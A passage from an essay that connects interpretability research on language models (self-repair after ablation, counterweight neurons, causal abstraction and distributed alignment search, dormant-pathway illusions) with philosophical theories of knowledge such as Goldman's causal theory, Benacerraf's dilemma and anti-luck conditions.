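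The prompts are apparently the same 1,209 that Saynova and colleagues examined, and about 510 of those might contain a cue to the answer. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and did not test whether the layer that took over used the same information as the one it replaced. If one layer stores the fact that Wagner played baseball, another might take over because baseball is a likely sport for an American with an old-fashioned name. The model would still answer "baseball", and the measurements would look the same as if both layers stored the fact.

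### Repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models and tested them on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

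"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair after removing attention heads in many of the later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the removed head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. The paper concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

Part of it does not come from other heads or MLP layers at all. Before the final step, the model divides the residual stream by a scale that depends on the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If S is the scale before the removal and S′ the scale afterwards, then

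change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so a 2% change in the scale has made up for 0.19 of the lost 0.5, even though no other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

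Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what an earlier head contributes. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often did much of this repair, but they differed between prompts. In one model, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

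Rushing and Nanda also found that GPT-2 small's backup name movers sometimes copy names on ordinary text in the intact model. This fits a hypothesis in which each layer reduces the error left by earlier ones. The first head that can do a task does it, and its output signals that the task is done. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal is missing and the next capable head does the task. They also report evidence against the hypothesis, including heads for basic operations that do not seem to have substitutes.

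They are not very worried about this for researchers who want to know which components take part in a task, since removing an important component usually has a visible effect even after partial repair. Partial repair can be more misleading about a particular correct answer. If the answer stays the same as long as the score is above zero, restoring 70% of the lost score may be enough to preserve it.

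### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair does have a single explanation. They propose that the components that seem to compensate for a removed one were already opposing it, and that ablation merely releases this opposition. To test this, they vary a component's signal by degrees instead of deleting it.

Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the attribute it named, such as the city where a building stands. The experiment used only the pairs in which a model judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. The outcome measure was the verdict margin, which is the average logit of words for the correct verdict minus the average for words for the wrong one.

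Ahmad and colleagues found that the verdict depended mostly on one neuron in Llama 3 and two in each of Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, which they call the core. When they replaced the core's value with its value from the partner statement, the total margin over each pair fell by between 52.7% and 56.6%, depending on the model. In Mistral it fell from 11.59 to 5.03. The average margin still favoured the correct verdict in every model, and the replacement did not usually change the answer. Reversing the average margin took a change to the core between one and two times as large.

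They describe any value v that an experimenter gives a core neuron as a dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the statement and on its partner, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the statement. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron alone, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. Suppose that a neuron is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner:

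| Value given to the neuron | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | 2 |

Setting the neuron to zero changes its signal rather than deleting it. On the true statement, it pushes the neuron past its value for a false one, and on the false statement, it doubles the signal that the statement is false. Ahmad and colleagues point out that in an ordinary ablation, the size of the change depends on the data and can differ for every pair of statements.

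They then studied what happens downstream of the core. From the weights alone, they picked out neurons and other directions that raise or lower words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". With the core held at dose λ, they gave each of these directions its value from the partner statement and measured how far the margin fell. This is the direction's contribution E, which is positive if it supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes it. For doses between −1 and 1 they propose the law

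E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. A direction with a negative γ is a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the core's signal on. Of the 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays.

A counterweight can look like repair. Suppose the margin is the sum of three contributions: 3λ from the core, −0.5 − λ from a counterweight, and 3 from the rest of the network.

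| Dose | Core | Counterweight | Rest | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing changed) | 3 | −1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

Removing the core's signal takes away 3, but the margin falls by only 2 because the counterweight subtracts 1 less. The counterweight follows the same rule throughout, though a researcher who compared the first two rows might mistakenly report that it had repaired a third of the damage.

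For one neuron in Qwen2.5, the fitted line for true statements is E = −1.779 − 1.162λ. It predicts a contribution of −2.94 in the unchanged model and −0.62 after a full swap of the core. The measured values were −2.86 and −0.50. The neuron's contribution rose by more than 2 but still counted against the correct verdict.

If a component switched on only after a loss, its contribution should stay flat until the core had lost enough signal and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then measured at ½ and −½. The lines predicted the new values with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. They repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small's name movers, and seven of the ten later heads they could test followed the law, all with a negative γ. Five of the seven were among Wang and colleagues' backup name movers, and the strongest of the seven by far was a negative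 name mover.

Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in the neurons checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two results are compatible because deleting a component usually shrinks the residual stream, while swapping in a value from another statement doesn't necessarily do so.

Ahmad and colleagues show that the response is smooth but not that it is exactly straight, so "law" overstates their evidence. They acknowledge that joining the neighbouring measurements predicted the values at ½ and −½ better than their line did. They count a direction as following the law if its γ differs reliably from zero, which does not test how well the line fits. Beyond a full swap, the response levels off and the line fails. They also studied only one task, read the answer at a single token, and looked for directions with recognisable vocabulary, so they can't say how common counterweights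 are elsewhere.

A negative γ doesn't always mean opposition, either. In the invented Eiffel Tower network, the backup route B contributes nothing when route A is at its full value of 3, and it contributes 3 when A is at 0. On this scale, its contribution is 1.5 − 1.5λ, which fits the law exactly, but B never opposes A. One neuron in Mistral looks much like B. Its own value is 0.095 and its γ is −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing in the unchanged model and about 0.19 after a full swap. The law covers both reserves and counterweights, so a researcher has to look at the contribution at a dose of 1 to tell them apart.

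In the models with two core neurons, changing both moved the downstream directions more than changing either one alone. In Mistral, the joint effect at lower doses was larger than the sum of the separate effects, like the positive number in the last column for the max network. Ahmad and colleagues explain that when they change only one core neuron, the other still carries part of the signal.

The experiment can't show whether the core neurons represent truth or plausibility, because the true statement in each pair is usually also the more plausible one.

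### A fifth leg under the table

Suppose researchers established that an answer had a truth-based route and a proxy route, either of which would have been enough. Whether the model knew the answer would then depend on what one thinks of beliefs with more support than they need. Goldman discusses such a belief in a footnote to his 1967 paper. Someone believes that there is a lake in a certain place, for reasons unrelated to the lake, and then goes there and sees it. The lake now helps to cause the belief, although he already had it. Goldman compares this to fitting a fifth leg flush under the top of a four-legged table. The fifth leg also helps to hold the table up, even though the table would stand without it.

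Goldman takes the same view of a belief that rests partly on a mistake. In a case he borrows from Keith Lehrer, Smith believes that someone in his office owns a Ford because he thinks that two colleagues, Jones and Brown, each own one. He is right about Jones and wrong about Brown. Goldman holds that Smith knows that someone in the office owns a Ford, because the connection through Jones is enough and his inference is warranted without the belief about Brown.

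This suggests that the model knows where Dickens was born if recall helped produce the answer and would have been enough without the name. Removing the name route may not reliably test this, because a network may respond by switching on a route that was idle. Three networks illustrate the problem. In the first, both routes are on, as in the max network. In each of the other two, one route is on and the other switches on only if the first is missing.

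| Network | Recall contributes | Name contributes | Score after removing either route | Score without the name, recall held at its original value | Score without recall, name held at its original value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes on | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Name on, recall in reserve | 0 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Recall on, name in reserve | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

In the second network, recall contributed nothing to the original answer and would contribute only if the other components failed. Removing the name alone doesn't reveal this, because the answer stays "England" in all three networks, and an experimenter who stopped there would conclude that each had relied on recall. Holding recall at its original value while removing the name does reveal it, because the score falls to −2.

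On Goldman's theory, the second network's answer is not knowledge, because the fact that Dickens was born in England played no part in producing it. Marshall Swain, however, held that a belief can be based on a reason that did not cause it, as long as the reason would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent. By that standard, the second network's answer could be based on recall.

Lehrer went further with an example of a lawyer who believes that his client is innocent because tarot cards say so. The cards prompt him to look at the evidence again, and he finds a complicated but sound argument for the client's innocence. His faith in the cards still sustains his belief, because the case is so emotional that the argument alone would not persuade him. Lehrer thought that the lawyer knows his client is innocent, because he has the sound argument and understands it. On a causal theory,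 he doesn't know, because the argument doesn't contribute to his belief.

A network can be in the lawyer's position if a probe reads the right birthplace from its activations but only the name affects the answer. If this counted as knowledge, an accurate probe would be almost sufficient evidence of knowledge. But the cow classifier encoded the cow's shape just as accurately and still based its classification on the grass. The lawyer is a more persuasive case of knowledge because he can follow the argument and explain why it is sound, whereas a probe can read a state from a network that has no comparable ability.

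The first network is harder to judge. Its recall route contributes 4, but removing that route would not change the score unless the experimenter held the name route at a low enough value. Goldman's table leg example supports counting the answer as knowledge. But the same network might also answer "England" for Rudyard Kipling, because his English name would activate the name route while recall favoured "India". Someone who thinks that knowledge requires dependence can say that the name alone settled both answers, and that the model got Dickens right by luck. Someone who requires only production can reply that recall supported the answer about Dickens and opposed the one about Kipling, so the two answers were produced differently.

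## Causal abstraction: testing a whole explanation at once

We could tell the Dickens networks apart because we had invented them and knew that each had a recall route and a name route. Nobody has such a description of a real network, so an experimenter has to guess the steps between question and answer and then test the guess. Goldman's theory calls for this too, at least when the knower has to reconstruct the causal chain by inference.

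Causal abstraction is a formal relation that holds between a simple causal model and a neural network when both respond alike to matching interventions. To test for it, researchers write their guess about how the network works as a small causal model, match its variables to parts of the network, and make the same change in both.

### Swapping part of a sum

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the method with a network that adds three digits. It might add the first two and then add the third:

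S = a + b

output = S + c

This small model is a hypothesis about the network, and an alignment pairs S with a location in the network that might hold it. An interchange intervention tests the alignment. While the network processes a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), the experimenter overwrites the activation at that location with its value from a source input, such as (4, 5, 6). This is activation patching, but the experimenter also makes the same swap in the small model, which gives an exact prediction. S becomes 4 + 5 = 9 and c is still 3, so the output should be 12. The correct sums for the two inputs are 6 and 15, so a patch that only carried over the source's answer would fail.

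Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of swaps on which the network and the small model agree:

IIA = (pairs for which both give the same output after the swap) / (all pairs tested)

Suppose that a network really does store a + b at location L1 and c at location L2, and then adds them. The correct alignment places S at L1. A wrong one places it at L2. With (1, 2, 3) as the base each time, four swaps give these outputs:

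| Source | Small model | Network, S placed at L1 | Network, S placed at L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| (4, 1, 5) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| (7, 0, 1) | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| (2, 1, 9) | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| IIA | | 100% | 25% |

The wrong alignment passes the swap with (4, 1, 5) by coincidence. The swap with (2, 1, 9) is a weak test because both inputs have S = 3. The output should stay at 6, so a location with no influence on the output would also pass. Geiger and colleagues therefore give special weight to swaps that should change the answer.

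A wrong hypothesis can also pass the test because of the pairs we choose. A network that adds b and c first and then adds a gives the right sum for every input, so we can't learn the order from its accuracy. The swap between (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) doesn't show the order either. If we assume S is at the location that holds b + c, the network outputs 1 + 11 = 12 after the swap, as the small model predicts. With (7, 0, 1) as the source, the network outputs 2, but the small model predicts 10.

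### From sums to sentences

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways. A version of BERT trained on the task was right on 88.5% of new examples, compared with 46.3% for an older type of network. The small model computed the relations between matching phrases in the two sentences (for example, an angry baker is always a baker) and used them to determine the answer.

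They took 1,000 examples that a network had classified correctly and ran swaps between all of them, a million ordered pairs, at each candidate location. They did not expect a perfect match, so they looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted output. For almost every phrase in the small model, this group was sizeable in BERT and much smaller in the older network.

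Within such a group, the small model describes how the network used that phrase in each of its answers. This suits a theory of knowledge better than an average does, because knowledge belongs to particular answers. But the search picks out the examples that pass, and some group would probably pass by chance. The older network and a BERT without the extra training serve as comparisons.

Probes could detect the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location that Geiger and colleagues examined in the same networks, but swaps showed that only a few of those locations stored it in a form that affected the verdict.

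According to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), a network has a particular causal structure when it satisfies certain counterfactual statements about interventions. The test therefore checks for dependence in Hall's sense, and backups can make its results misleading. The general theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) helps with this by letting an experimenter copy values from several sources at once, or from a run that already contained a swap. Using the base input as one of the sources holds the part copied from it at its original value. We used this method to expose the network that named England from the sound of "Dickens" while its recall route was in reserve.

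### Letting a search find the alignment

A variable in a real network may not have any neurons to itself. It may instead correspond to a direction, or several directions, that many neurons share. The experimenter can swap the reading along one direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If d is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h(base) + (h(source)·d − h(base)·d) d

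Suppose that d = (0.6, 0.8), the base activation is (2, 1) and the source activation is (0, 5). The readings along d are 2 and 4, so the new activation is h′ = (2, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, 2.6). Its reading along d is now 4, while its reading along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is still 1. The operation is the same as steering, except that the source run determines how far to move the activation along d.

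Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the directions automatically, so the experimenter does not have to test many locations by hand. It starts with an arbitrary rotation of the activation, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two runs and compares the network's answer with the small model's. It then adjusts the rotation to reduce the disagreement and repeats this over many pairs, while the network's own parameters stay fixed. Because DAS trains the alignment to produce the result that would confirm the hypothesis, high agreement is weak evidence without controls.

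### Four ways to check a price

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, used an extended version of DAS on Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. They told it to say yes only if an item cost between two given prices, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave it an amount. Alpaca was right about 85% of the time. They then wrote four small models that solve the task perfectly and tested which one Alpaca's internal states resembled.

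| Variable in the small model | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

A single swap can distinguish these hypotheses. Suppose the base prompt is about 3.50 dollars with limits of 1.30 and 8.55, and the source prompt is about 2.00 dollars with limits of 3.00 and 7.00. Copying "not above the lower limit" from the source should change the answer to no, while copying the source's range should leave it as yes, because 3.50 lies between 3.00 and 7.00.

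The results favour the two hypotheses in which Alpaca compares the amount with the limits, and these comparisons determine whether yes or no is correct. The truth-maker in this task is in the prompt, as the cow was in the photograph, so the result covers most of the causal chain.

Wu and colleagues checked whether the search had merely found a way to change the network's answer. They learned an alignment for the range from 5.49 to 8.49 and tested it, unchanged, on the range from 2.51 to 5.51. The best IIA was 0.94 on the old range and 0.95 on the new one. It was 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". They then ran the search on a network of the same design with random weights, which could not do the task at all. Some alignments reached an IIA of 0.69, about the score from always giving the most common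 answer, but fell to zero on all of these checks.

Wu and colleagues also tested 1,000 prompts that Alpaca had answered wrongly. The best IIA was still 0.71, and the pattern across layers and tokens was much the same. They suggest that the model may use the same mechanism in these cases and narrowly miss the right answer. If so, a wrong answer is not always evidence that the model used a cue.

### Predicting which answers will be right

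If a model gets its correct answers from a mechanism that tracks the truth, the presence of that mechanism should predict when the model will be right, including on unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, including the price task and completing sentences about John and Mary.

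They call their main method counterfactual simulation. For the price task, it starts from prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. The experimenter runs the model on a new prompt, takes the state that should hold the comparison with the limits, and copies it into the runs on the older prompts. If those runs then give the answers that the small model predicts, the new run must have contained the comparison in a usable form. The method then predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is right, without the experimenter needing to know the correct answer.

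Huang and colleagues then changed things that should not matter, such as the currency sign. Llama's accuracy on the price task fell from 96% to 91% when a lira sign replaced the dollar sign. They measured by AUROC how well each method ranked correct answers above wrong ones:

| Method of predicting correctness | Dollar sign | Lira sign |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its output | 0.793 | 0.631 |
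| A probe for correctness on the prompt's last token | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probe did best on familiar prompts and was little better than guessing at distinguishing between lira prompts. Presumably it had learned features that accompanied correct answers in its training set. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings, but it did less well where researchers know little about the mechanism. On multiple-choice questions about subjects from law to algebra, where the small model captured only the format, the model's confidence was a slightly better guide than counterfactual simulation on familiar prompts (0.810 against 0.785).

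A model that relies on a cue can be right by luck, because its answers are correct only while the cue matches the truth. Huang and colleagues' result suggests that many of Llama's correct answers on the changed prompts were not lucky in this way, since they tended to come with the state that the task requires. The same test can help find lucky answers. If an answer is right but the copied state doesn't have the expected effect in other runs, the model may have reached the answer by another route.

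The method can only suggest that an answer was lucky. Huang and colleagues scored it on whether answers were right, not on why they were right, and even with a score of 0.856 it puts about one pair of answers in seven in the wrong order. The model may also have reached its answer through a sound mechanism that nobody has thought of, instead of the expected one.

They also found that a high IIA does not guarantee good predictions. Some states in early layers had strong effects when swapped but were poor predictors of whether the final answer would be right, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. So a model can hold the truth-relevant variable, pass the swap test for it, and still make an error in a later step.

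### Several explanations that pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a perfect score picks out a single explanation. They trained networks small enough to test exhaustively. One computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The same function has several recipes:

XOR = (A or B) and not (A and B)

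XOR = (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Méloux and colleagues tried to align two such recipes with the network and found 159 different alignments with an IIA of 100%. Both recipes had perfect alignments, and the variables of a single recipe could be matched to several different parts of the network. When they repeated the search on networks with hidden layers of two to five neurons, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one.

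They also tried the opposite strategy of first finding parts of the network that can do the task alone, then working out what each part computes. The XOR network contained 85 such parts, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, which leaves few swaps on which an alignment could fail. The number of explanations fell as networks had to compute more functions at once, but it stopped falling at about four functions. It is unclear how far the problem extends to language models. Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales needs to show why.

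Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that complex systems have no one true division into parts, so they would not expect a single answer. A biologist can explain the same animal in terms of organs or cells, and the better choice depends on what the explanation is for. But those two explanations are compatible because they are at different levels, whereas Méloux and colleagues found competing explanations with the level and purpose held fixed.

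Some of these rival explanations make little difference to whether the network knows the answer. Either recipe for XOR uses both inputs in a way that makes the answer correct, so it hardly matters which one the network follows. The difference matters when the answer depends on the truth-relevant variable in one surviving explanation and on a proxy in another.

This can happen in the cow classifier, whose answer depends on grass. Suppose the small model says "cow" exactly when a variable V, which stands for the presence of a cow, is 1, and we place V at the unit G, which detects grass. If every test picture shows either a cow on grass or an empty beach, every swap succeeds. Copying G from an empty beach into the run on a cow changes the answer to "not a cow", and copying it the other way changes the answer to "cow", as the small model predicts. The IIA is 100%, and we would wrongly conclude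 that the classifier's answer depends on the cow.

| Test pictures | Swaps that succeed | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass, empty beach | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| The same two, plus cow on a beach and empty meadow | 8 of 16 | 50% |

The counts include swaps of a picture with itself. With all four pictures, a swap fails whenever the source is the cow on the beach or the empty meadow, because G and V differ in those pictures. So a perfect score may mean only that the test set had no pictures of a cow without grass or grass without a cow.

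### Alignments flexible enough to fit anything

DAS considers only rotations, which assumes that variables correspond to directions. The formal definition of causal abstraction does not require this, and some variables may not have that form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment can be any reversible function of each layer's activations, then any algorithm that gives the same outputs as a network can be aligned perfectly with it.

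The proof assumes that the inputs can be listed, as texts can, and that every layer produces different activations for different inputs. It also assumes that, for every possible output, each layer has some activation that leads to it, and that the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models meet these conditions at least approximately.

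Such an alignment can exist because, if every input has its own activation, a flexible enough function can work like a lookup table. It maps each activation to the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input, and stores this value as a separate coordinate. After the swap, the function has to turn the new coordinates back into an activation. Many combinations of coordinates never occur in an ordinary run, so the function can send each of them to some activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The swap then always succeeds, but its success comes from the alignment rather than from the network.

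Sutter and colleagues showed that a search can find such alignments in practice, using a second, reversible neural network as the alignment. They tested Pythia language models on completing "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The small causal model had one variable, for the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger language models had learned the task, but the flexible alignments scored perfectly even on untrained models with random weights. Rotations came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model learned.

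The theorem proves only that a perfect alignment exists, and Sutter and colleagues note that a search with limited data might not find it, or that it might fail on new inputs. However, they measured accuracy on pairs kept out of the search, so testing on more examples of the same kind isn't enough protection. Wu and colleagues ran stricter checks, changing the price range or the weights of the random network, but they tested only rotations.

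Flexible probes raise the same difficulty. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to choose how complex an alignment may be. Rotations could miss a variable that the model stores in some other form. I think this calls for more caution about failures than about successes. If a rotation fails, the variable may still be there, but if a rotation passes strict controls, its success is hard to explain unless the network did much of the computing.

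### Answers through a dormant pathway

Even a single direction can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that returns the number it receives. It has three hidden units and computes

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The third unit carries the number. The first also holds the number but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. If the base input is 3 and the source input is 7, patching has these results:

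| What the experimenter patches | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Third unit | (3, 0, 7) | 7 |
| First unit | (7, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Second unit | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The direction halfway between the first and second units | (5, 2, 3) | 7 |

Patching along the halfway direction works as well as patching the third unit, although the network never uses that direction. The first unit supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the patch puts part of that difference into the second unit, which the network normally leaves at 0. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway. DAS is liable to find such directions because it searches for any direction that changes the answer in the right way.

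They found a real example in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing sentences about John and Mary. Wang and colleagues had given MLP layer 8 no significant role in their account of this task, but DAS identified a direction there that seemed to carry the order of the names. Patching along that direction reduced the logit difference between the two names by 46.7% on average. Patching the whole layer, which should have included any such information, slightly increased the difference.

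An MLP layer has more hidden units than outputs, so changes in many directions among those units don't affect what the layer adds to the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, this is true of at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions. When Makelov and colleagues removed the ineffective part of the direction and patched again, the reduction shrank from 46.7% to 13.5%. For comparison, they patched a direction in the residual stream at the same layer, where earlier work gave good reason to expect the information. The reduction there was 140.7%, enough to reverse the average preference, and was still 127.5% after the same removal.

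The illusion may also explain Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing a fact does not predict where an edit will succeed. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME-style edit is roughly equivalent to patching along one direction, so it can also work through a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

They admit that the distinction in their three-unit network is partly artificial. If we describe the hidden layer with rotated axes, the halfway direction can take the role of the one that carries the number, so which direction is responsible depends on the choice of axes. In a transformer, such a redescription would have to mix the activations of different components, which makes it much less natural.

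A group led by Wu replied in 2024. Méloux and colleagues summarise one argument from the reply: the directions DAS finds are useful explanations because they still let a researcher predict and control the model's behaviour. This is a good defence if the aim is control, but not if the aim is knowledge, because a pathway that can change an answer may not have produced the original one, as with the idle backup route in the Eiffel Tower network.

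### What to settle before the test

Each of these problems gives a search some freedom to make a hypothesis pass, so experimenters should remove as much of that freedom as they can before seeing any results. For example, to test whether a model completes "Charles Dickens was born in" with "England" because it recalls his birthplace, they should write down two small models, one in which the answer depends on a birthplace variable and one in which it depends on the kind of name. They should then choose pairs for which the two models give different answers, such as the patch from Rudyard Kipling into Goethe.

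They should also decide what kind of alignment to allow. A rotation with a small, fixed number of swapped coordinates is a reasonable choice if they run the same search on a network with random weights and on a random rotation. They also need independent evidence for the location. If patching the whole component has no effect, a direction inside it that changes the answer is suspect. They can also remove the part of the direction that later layers can't read and check whether the effect remains.

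Experimenters should then test the learned alignment on people who did not appear in the search, in sentences with different wording. They should count only swaps meant to change the answer, and count a success only when the answer itself changes. In Makelov and colleagues' experiment, the patch reduced the logit difference by an average of 46.7% but switched the answer only 4.2% of the time.

Suppose the birthplace model predicts 90% of the swaps and the name model 10%. That would be strong evidence that the network stores birthplaces and uses them, but it would not show that the network does so for Dickens, whose swaps might be among the 10% that the birthplace model gets wrong. To find out, the experimenters have to use his own run as the base for swaps that change the name but not the birthplace, and the reverse, while holding any backups at their original values.

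## Arithmetic circuits and knowledge of mathematical truths

Dickens could have been born in France, which would have made "England" the wrong answer, but 36 + 59 could not have equaled anything but 95. Also, an eruption leaves lava, but the fact that 36 + 59 is 95 doesn't cause anything, so it can't cause a belief. If knowledge always required a causal connection to the fact that makes a belief true, neither people nor models would know any arithmetic.

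Goldman avoided this conclusion by keeping the older analysis for mathematics, on which justified true belief is enough for knowledge. But people can be right by luck about mathematics too. In an example from *Global Safety*, a paper on knowledge of necessary truths, Paige works out 12 × 13 on a calculator, which shows 156. She has no reason to distrust the calculator, but it is broken and gives random answers. Her belief is true and presumably justified, yet she doesn't know that 12 × 13 is 156. Mathematical knowledge therefore also needs a condition that rules out luck, which a causal connection to the truth-maker can't provide.

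### Benacerraf's dilemma

Paul Benacerraf made this difficulty famous in *Mathematical Truth* (1973). If we read "there is a prime number between 90 and 100" in the same way as "there is a city between Rome and Naples", it is about an object, the number 97, which has no place or date. This reading explains what makes the statement true, but Benacerraf favoured a causal account of knowledge, and 97 has no causal connection to anybody's beliefs. He called the alternative a combinatorial account, in which a statement is true because, for example, it can be proved from certain axioms. People can follow proofs, so knowledge becomes easy to explain. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge*, such accounts seem implausible as accounts of what mathematical statements mean.

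Clarke-Doane (2016) points out in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?* that this argument lost much of its force when philosophers abandoned the causal theory. Hartry Field restated it without the theory. He grants that our mathematical beliefs are true and that we may have good reasons for them, and asks why they match the facts so well. He thinks that if this match seems impossible to explain even in principle, that undermines the beliefs.

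Clarke-Doane replies that a true belief could easily have been false in only two ways. The fact might have been different while the belief stayed the same, or the belief might have been different while the fact stayed the same. Mathematical facts could not have been different, so only the second way applies to mathematical beliefs. Evolution may have made our most basic mathematical beliefs inevitable, in which case they are safe, though Clarke-Doane admits this is speculative. Whether a network could easily have given a different answer is easier to investigate, because an experimenter can reword the question or disturb an activation and see whether "95" changes to another number.

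### Lucky calculators

The usual anti-luck conditions don't help with Paige's case. Sensitivity requires that she would not believe that 12 × 13 is 156 if it were false. It could not be false, so on the standard reading of such conditionals she meets the condition automatically. Safety has the same defect, as Roland and Cogburn's *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths* shows with another calculator. A neighbour's experiments have damaged Sam's calculator so that it reports every number as prime. He enters 131,071, which happens to be prime, and believes the result. His belief counts as safe because 131,071 is prime in every situation in which he believes it is.

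One reply, proposed in *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions*, is that a belief is safe if the person could not easily have believed a false answer to the same question. Paige fails this test, because her calculator could have shown 146. Sam seems to pass it, because his calculator would have called 131,071 prime whatever happened. To exclude him, we have to consider other questions too. Timothy Williamson does this by asking whether the method could just as easily have led to a false belief about something else. Sam fails this broader test, because his calculator would also have called 131,072 prime, although it is even.

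Roland and Cogburn then add a benevolent demon who makes sure Sam's broken calculator shows only correct answers, so the method could not easily have gone wrong on any question.

| Calculator | Could easily give a false answer to the same question | Could easily give a false answer to another question |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | Yes |
| Calls every number prime | No | Yes |
| Broken, with a demon correcting it | No | No |
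| Working | No | No |

If Sam still lacks knowledge in the third case, these conditions are not sufficient for knowledge. Knowledge depends on what produces the right answers as well as how many there are.

If we vary the question, we also have to decide what counts as the same method. *Global Safety* adapts an example from a later book by Goldman, in which Tom takes his temperature with a thermometer picked at random from a box and happens to pick the only one that works. His method could easily have misled him if we describe it as "using a thermometer from this box", but not if we describe it as "using this thermometer". *Global Safety* concludes that we should count only good methods and then ask whether the person could easily have formed a false belief anywhere in the same inquiry.

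*Against global method safety* objects that such tests are too strict, since a method may have only one possible result. A child who has memorized only 7 × 8 = 56 seems to know it, although the child could not work out 7 × 9.

In a neural network, we can define the method more precisely as the mechanism that produced the answer. Like Tom's box of thermometers, a language model might have a sound mechanism for two-digit sums and a poor one for ten-digit sums. An experimenter who can tell which mechanism produced an answer can judge the answer by that mechanism alone.

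### Dependence without a cause

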